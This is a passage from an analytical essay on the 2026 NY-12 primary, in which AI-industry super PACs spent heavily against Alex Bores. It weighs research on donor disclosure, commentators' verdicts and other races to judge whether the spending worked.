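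*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, 2015) compared attacks by a candidate with attacks by an unfamiliar group, with and without disclosure of the group's donors. The group's attack worked better than the candidate's when its donors were undisclosed, but the two were about equally effective when the donors were disclosed.

In that study, naming the donors reduced the effect of the group's advertisement to that of an ordinary attack by a rival candidate, which can still do damage. Neither study supports the claim Bores's campaign was making by spring, that exposing the donors makes an attack help its target overall.

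In a later set of experiments by Dowling and Wichowsky, *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), participants saw the same negative advertisement credited to a candidate, a party or an independent group. The candidate who stood to gain did best when it was credited to a group, apparently because many voters did not connect him with it. Lasher was in that position in June, when Think Big attacked his main rival and he could criticize Think Big for it.

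The experiments differ from the NY-12 race in ways that could make the effect in Manhattan larger or smaller. It could be larger because learning that Trump's biggest recent donor paid for an advertisement should bother a Democratic primary voter more than learning that some company did. Voters there also heard about the donors repeatedly, rather than once as in the experiments.

However, participants in an experiment get the information whether they want it or not. Think Big's advertisements named Think Big, so voters had to learn about Brockman from Bores, his allies or the press. Those who heard it from Bores also had reason to discount it, because he was the candidate under attack. By June, voters could also hear that AI investors were funding the advertisements for Bores, and that disclosure should have weakened those advertisements in the same way. The studies tested one attack from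 one side, so they don't show what happens when each side exposes the other's donors.

The theme most likely weakened the attacks but did not cancel them out. That fits the February poll, in which voters had heard mostly bad things about Bores but slightly more of them liked him than disliked him.

### Failure, victory or draw

The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Leading the Future's plan had already collapsed. The plan copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, which she said had succeeded because most voters pay no attention to cryptocurrency. A politician who opposed that industry risked millions of dollars in attacks and gained almost nothing. She called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance". Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI, she wrote, so the same threat could make a politician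 more popular.

Piper published before the count, so her argument doesn't depend on who won. Bores's rise to joint front-runner was already a bad sign for a group that wanted to make an example of him. Her claim about voters is less secure. The Blue Rose ranking supports what she says about the direction of public concern, but not about its level in 2026. Bores's defeat is also at least weak evidence against her claim, since she would surely have counted a win as further proof.

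On primary day, a spokesperson for Leading the Future told Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war and had put $21 million into Bores's campaign through five "dark-money super PACs". The group said it was proud to stand against this. The $21 million figure is close to other counts, but Leading the Future's attack on Bores came first.

When Axios asked Josh Vlasto about Bores's loss, he did not claim credit, and said the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". Another possible explanation is that the winner had also backed the RAISE Act, so a victory statement would have looked odd and might have annoyed a new congressman.

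Several reporters called the contest between Leading the Future and Public First a draw. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) used the word in its headline, but reported that Bores's popularity had surged after Leading the Future targeted him. Rogelberg reached nearly the same verdict, that Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat and Public First had failed to elect the candidate it wanted.

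"Draw" is a fair description of what the two networks got for their policies, but Public First and Bores lost the contest for the seat. Leading the Future said in November that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost, though that doesn't show that its money caused the defeat. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A defeat may help a group send that signal even if the group didn't cause it, as Sherrod Brown's defeat may have helped Fairshake.

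It is hard to collect evidence on whether Bores's race deterred other politicians from challenging the AI industry. Axios concluded from the June primaries that "challenging the industry isn't proving politically toxic", and it cited candidates who were still doing so. But those examples leave out any legislator who quietly dropped an AI bill because of what happened to Bores.

### Other candidates who attacked AI money

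The clearest comparison is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. In his state Senate campaign he attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and he won on the day Bores lost, Axios reported.

Attacking Trump's donors would have offended Fiefia's Republican voters, so he used only the part of Bores's theme about the industry's wealth and its wish to avoid regulation. His victory suggests that this version is at least viable in either party. It doesn't show that the version wins votes, because no poll isolates its effect. On the same day, Karianne Lisonbee lost her challenge to Representative Blake Moore after making his position on a huge proposed data center a central issue, so Utah Republicans did not simply reward whoever was hardest on the AI industry.

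Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost in November, Stan reported. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But it was a poor year for Republicans generally. In New York, the Democratic share of the House vote rose by more than four points. The candidates with AI money behind them could have lost even if their opponents never mentioned it. Their defeats show that the money couldn't save them, but not that voters punished them for having the industry's support.

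A second test as direct as NY-12 may not come soon. It would require a super PAC with famous donors to single out a candidate and spend millions against them, which Leading the Future did to nobody else in 2026. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".
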